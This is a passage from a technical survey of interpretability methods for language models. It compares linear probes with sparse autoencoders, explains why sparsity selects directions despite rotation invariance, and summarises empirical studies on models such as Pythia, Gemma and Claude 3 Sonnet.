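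A probe can find only what someone has labelled. Sparse autoencoders learn many directions without labels, and their supporters hoped these would also make better classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. It compared standard classifiers trained on the model's activations, including L2 logistic regression, with L1 logistic regression on up to 128 autoencoder features.

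For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods changed the choice on only 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoder probes also brought no overall benefit when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels contained errors, and they often generalised worse. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French translations of them.

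The study also illustrates how a hidden dependence on axes can distort a comparison. Earlier work had taken each autoencoder feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text and had done the same for each coordinate of the activations. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately is not rotation-invariant, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly. They replaced it with a probe that computes

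Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q),

where xₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned directions. This uses only dot products, so any rotation can be absorbed into q and v. The autoencoder probes had beaten probes on the last token in 19.6 percent of datasets. Against the better baseline, their share fell to 8.7 percent.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output towards them. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of existing autoencoder features, and gave the supervised methods 144 examples per concept. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, instructing the model worked best, followed by finetuning. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task. However, the supervised methods learned from labelled examples, while the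 autoencoders depended on how well an automatic label described a feature.

The steering result is disputed. Based on AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 9B, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who review 138 studies, cite a multilingual benchmark in which difference in means scored 84.5 on the model's activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. They caution that the two methods used different layers, so the choice of features may not explain the whole gap. They also attribute some disagreements about classification to weak baselines.

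On present evidence, a researcher who has labels and wants to detect a known property should start with a linear probe. This evidence gives little indication of which method is better for discovering properties nobody thought to label.

### What the label decides

Suppose a supervised probe finds a direction in a language model's residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. If we rotate the residual stream at random and adjust the weights to compensate, as Elhage and colleagues did, that direction rotates too. An L2 probe retrained on the new activations is as accurate as before, and adding the rotated direction to the activations still changes the model's true-or-false answers in the same way. But each unit now measures a different mixture of features. A probe's success therefore doesn't establish whether individual units each track one property or are no more interpretable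 than random directions.

Probing shows that a representation can be interpretable without a privileged basis. This does not refute the claim that individual units need one to be interpretable, because the labels used to train a probe, rather than the architecture, determine its direction.

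## Directions found by sparse dictionary learning

Sparse dictionary learning finds directions without the labels used to train a probe. Researchers instead assume that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary, and search for the dictionary that best fits the activations. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

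Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. For an activation vector x, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ.

Each row fᵢ of the matrix M is one direction in the dictionary and has length 1. The first line gives a strength cᵢ for each direction, and the second adds up the directions in those proportions to rebuild x. Training changes M and b, but not the language model, to minimise the average of

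‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by the constant α, is an L1 penalty that favours using few directions for each input. Many later SAEs use separate matrices for the encoder, which computes c, and the decoder, which holds the directions. Papers often call the hidden units "features", but experiments are needed to determine whether such a unit matches a feature of the language model.

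A dictionary can contain more directions than the layer has coordinates. For example, the earlier decoder for French, computer code and poetry in a two-unit layer is the first step of an SAE with three directions 120 degrees apart and b = 0. If only one feature is present, this SAE reconstructs the activation vector exactly.

The method works equally well when the activations are rotated. If a rotation R turns every x into Rx and MRᵀ replaces M, then (MRᵀ)(Rx) = Mx, so c and the penalty stay the same. The new reconstruction is (MRᵀ)ᵀc = Rx̂, which is as far from Rx as x̂ was from x. The best dictionary for the rotated activations is therefore a rotated copy of the best dictionary for the original ones.

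Rotating the activations and learned weights together changes an L1 probe's penalty, which applies to weights on the native axes. It leaves an SAE's penalty unchanged because that penalty applies to strengths along the dictionary's own directions. Researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, whose updates depend on the axes, so training on rotated activations could still produce a dictionary that isn't just a rotated copy of the original.

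### How sparsity selects directions

If every activation vector in a two-unit layer is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the absolute values of each vector's coordinates add up to 1. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have an absolute value of about 0.71, and the sum is about 1.41. The vector's ordinary length is 1 on both sets of axes, so length cannot be used to tell them apart. Minimising the sum of absolute values over all rotations recovers the original axes, apart from their order and signs.

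This also works when the features do not lie on the native axes. In the earlier example, French is (0.71, 0.71) and code is (−0.71, 0.71). If each text contains exactly one of them, the sum of absolute values is 1.41 on the native axes but only 1 along the feature directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, fails here because the two vectors differ only along (1, 0). It returns the native axes, where neither unit is specific to one feature.

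Some data do not favour any pair of axes. If the two coordinates are independent Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the average sum of their absolute values is about 1.6σ on every pair of perpendicular axes. When features are not sparse, minimising this sum can select the wrong axes. Suppose both features are present in every input, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average sum is then 1 along the feature directions but 0.94 on axes at 45 degrees to them. The selection therefore depends on how features occur in the data, and it works only if they are sparse.

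### Recovering more directions than dimensions

A rotation provides only as many axes as the layer has units, so recovering features in superposition requires a larger dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that estimating how strongly each feature is present is a different problem from finding the feature directions.

Suppose first that a researcher already has the directions. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, and k the number of features active at once. By a classical theorem, minimising the summed absolute strengths recovers the correct ones whenever

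k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For three directions 120 degrees apart, μ is 0.5, so the theorem applies only when one feature is active. Two active features would be ambiguous if strengths could be negative, because French plus poetry gives the same vector as code at strength −1. All three at equal strength cancel out, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one where none is active.

Other guarantees hold for many more active features if the directions are well spread, as random directions usually are. The number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of d then grows only in proportion to k log(d/k).

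Finding unknown directions is harder. If each input combines at most k features without noise, and no two combinations of k features can produce the same vector, then enough examples of every combination determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. But 3,200 features with 20 active at a time have more than 10⁵¹ combinations, too many to sample. Guarantees that need less data rely on stronger assumptions about how features occur, and nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for a language model's activations. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best possible SAE contains the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the right directions.

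Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input, and each of four kinds of SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest units for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common features.

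The largest cosine between any two of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions is about 0.5, so the classical theorem would again cover only one active feature. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible far beyond that limit, but recovery depends on the chosen sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when researchers raised the number of active units from 20 to 50.

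### Unlabelled directions in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates and no architecturally privileged basis. They scored how well a description in words predicts a direction's activity:

1. GPT-4 reads five text fragments that strongly activate the direction and writes a description.
2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the activity on ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random.
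3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

The first five SAE directions in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third responded to the letter W and the fifth to legal terms.

The researchers compared 150 SAE directions per layer with native axes, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data are least Gaussian. In the early layers, the SAE directions scored far higher on average than all the alternatives. ICA was the best alternative and scored about the same as the SAE in layer 4. In layer 5, the last layer, the SAE scored hardly better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that late directions are often easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring method does not measure.

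The advantage did not come from having more directions than coordinates, since dictionaries with fewer than 512 directions scored about as well. It also did not come mainly from the bias b, which is usually negative and sets an SAE unit to zero when its reading is weak. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per input, as Cunningham and colleagues did, closed only a small part of the gap.

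The native axes of the residual stream scored no higher than random directions. But an earlier report from the same project, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, describes a test in layer 2 in which native axes clearly beat random directions and matched the SAE. This happened because values on some native axes stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then separates that passage from others but does not predict which tokens within it have the highest values. When the researchers scored strongly activating passages and random passages separately, the SAE did best.

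This may partly explain why de Varda and colleagues found a modest advantage for native axes. For sentences, they averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens, which would preserve any information a coordinate carries about the whole passage.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob", and replaced the strengths of selected directions with those from a version with a different name. In layer 11 of the larger Pythia-410M, they needed fewer SAE directions than PCA directions to bring the predictions equally close to those for the other name. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which supports the idea that sparsity selects the useful directions.

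### Millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Pythia-70M is tiny, so results on it do not show whether the method works on commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In each, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

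One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. Raising its strength made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative strength made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

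Templeton and colleagues chose these examples partly because they were easy to interpret. They also compared 100 random SAE units with 100 random MLP neurons, and automatic descriptions predicted the activity of the SAE units significantly better than that of the neurons.

The residual stream contains the summed outputs of all earlier MLPs, whose neurons do have privileged axes, so an SAE might just recover those neurons. To check this, Templeton and colleagues correlated a random sample of units from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the units, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. That rules out a close one-to-one match for most units, but polysemantic neurons could still produce these directions. A neuron that responded equally to 12 independent features would have a correlation of about 0.29 with each.

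Researchers had already used probes to find interpretable directions in layers without an architecturally privileged basis. These results show that they can also find such directions without first deciding what to look for.

### The same method on MLP neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. That layer has an architecturally privileged basis, so the study can test whether such a basis is sufficient to make the neurons interpretable. Finding interpretable directions there cannot show that a privileged basis is unnecessary.

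One of the researchers scored 162 SAE units and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid judging a neuron only by its strongest activations, he examined examples from its whole range. He considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for SAE units and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented.

One sparse autoencoder unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the unit. The unit's direction had weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with the unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

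Bricken and colleagues also trained transformers in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This prevents superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example explains why. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off:

- If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token correctly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
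- If the neuron is on for A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so even a privileged basis combined with extreme sparsity is not sufficient to make neurons monosemantic in a network trained to predict text.

### Interpretable directions in untrained networks

High interpretability scores do not show that a network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE unit, then judged whether marked tokens in new texts matched the description. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance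 only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A network with random weights can preserve which token it received. Individual tokens are rare, so an SAE can find a direction for each one, and a description such as "the word 'file'" will predict that direction's activity well. This supports the claim that sparse data can make directions interpretable without any contribution from the architecture or training. However, such a direction may reflect the text more than the model.

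Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each SAE unit's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and found many units that responded to a single token, but they could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues likewise found that scores differed more clearly between trained and random networks in small models than in large ones.

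Interventions provide better evidence that a trained model uses a direction, because an SAE learns only from activations, not from what later layers do with them. If changing a direction's strength alters the output as its description predicts, as with the code-error direction, the text alone cannot explain the effect.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, some with the encoder fixed at its random starting values and some with the decoder fixed. In a third version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

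One test measured causal editing. For example, researchers swap the strengths of some SAE units between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The table gives the editing scores for one type of SAE and the explained variance for another:

| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
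| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version with limited movement also nearly matched the fully trained SAE on automatic interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs.

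The version with limited movement is not fully random, because small movements can bring a decoder direction quite close to a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, unrelated directions in Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 coordinates, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder also trains as usual.

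The fully fixed versions are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table. They did relatively better at detecting concepts with a single unit, where accuracy was 0.70 with a fixed decoder, the same as for the fully trained SAE, and 0.65 with a fixed encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance. The accuracy of the best unit for a concept is therefore weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

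### Reconstruction errors and split features

SAEs also leave out part of the activations. Replacing Pythia-70M's layer 2 residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

Larger dictionaries can reduce the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues replaced the one-layer transformer's MLP activations with the reconstruction and measured how much of the MLP's contribution to prediction remained. With 4,096 directions, 79 percent remained, and in their best case, with 131,072 directions, 94.5 percent did. In experiments that change only a few directions, researchers can also add back the part of the activations that the reconstruction misses, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend. This separates the effect of the change from the damage caused by reconstruction, but the missing part remains unexplained.

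The directions also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 directions, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They call this feature splitting, and conjecture that the model has many closely related features which a small dictionary summarises. The distinction between kinds of base64 was real and unexpected, which supports this view but doesn't establish how many directions a complete dictionary should have.

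Sparsity can also combine features that a person would keep separate. Suppose a model represents "capital city" and "Paris" along perpendicular directions, and a text about Paris activates both at strength 1. If each direction has its own unit, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the "Paris" unit instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent the text by itself at strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction, but the "capital city" unit no longer activates for Paris. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this problem, known as absorption, and warn that an inactive unit does not prove that the information is missing.

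Sparsity gives researchers a reason to choose some directions over others, but it does not determine a unique set. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity changed smoothly, and no point stood out as correct. They consider this some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct.

### The privileged basis inside the autoencoder

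An SAE applies an activation function to each of its hidden units, so the units are neurons in the strict sense and their basis is architecturally privileged. The L1 penalty favours the same axes. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE closely resembles an MLP layer. Researchers who interpret SAE units are therefore reading individual units in a privileged basis that they built themselves.

Without an activation function, a penalty or some other restriction on the weights, the symmetry argument would also apply to this new layer, so its axes would be interchangeable with rotated ones. This partly restores the claim that a privileged basis is necessary, because these researchers added a layer whose axes are not interchangeable to obtain units worth interpreting from the residual stream.

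This does not make the residual stream's own basis privileged. Directions can also be singled out without an activation function. Independent component analysis (ICA) computes the value along each direction as a weighted sum, and it chooses directions whose values have non-Gaussian distributions. It did as well as the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in one layer of Pythia-70M.

The SAE's privileged basis also does not guarantee interpretable units. Cunningham and colleagues trained a dictionary without a sparsity penalty. It still applied a ReLU to every unit, but it lost its advantage in the test with names. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of the units had interpretability scores above 0.7.

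SAE units could be polysemantic for the same reasons as ordinary neurons, a possibility Bricken and colleagues describe as superposition "all the way down". They expect the risk to be smaller because an SAE minimises squared error instead of the loss used to predict text. In the example with four features, the squared error is 0.5 whether the neuron is on for one feature or for two, so training does not favour the polysemantic neuron. They still do not believe that their SAE units are completely monosemantic, and suspect that some polysemanticity remains in the weaker activations.
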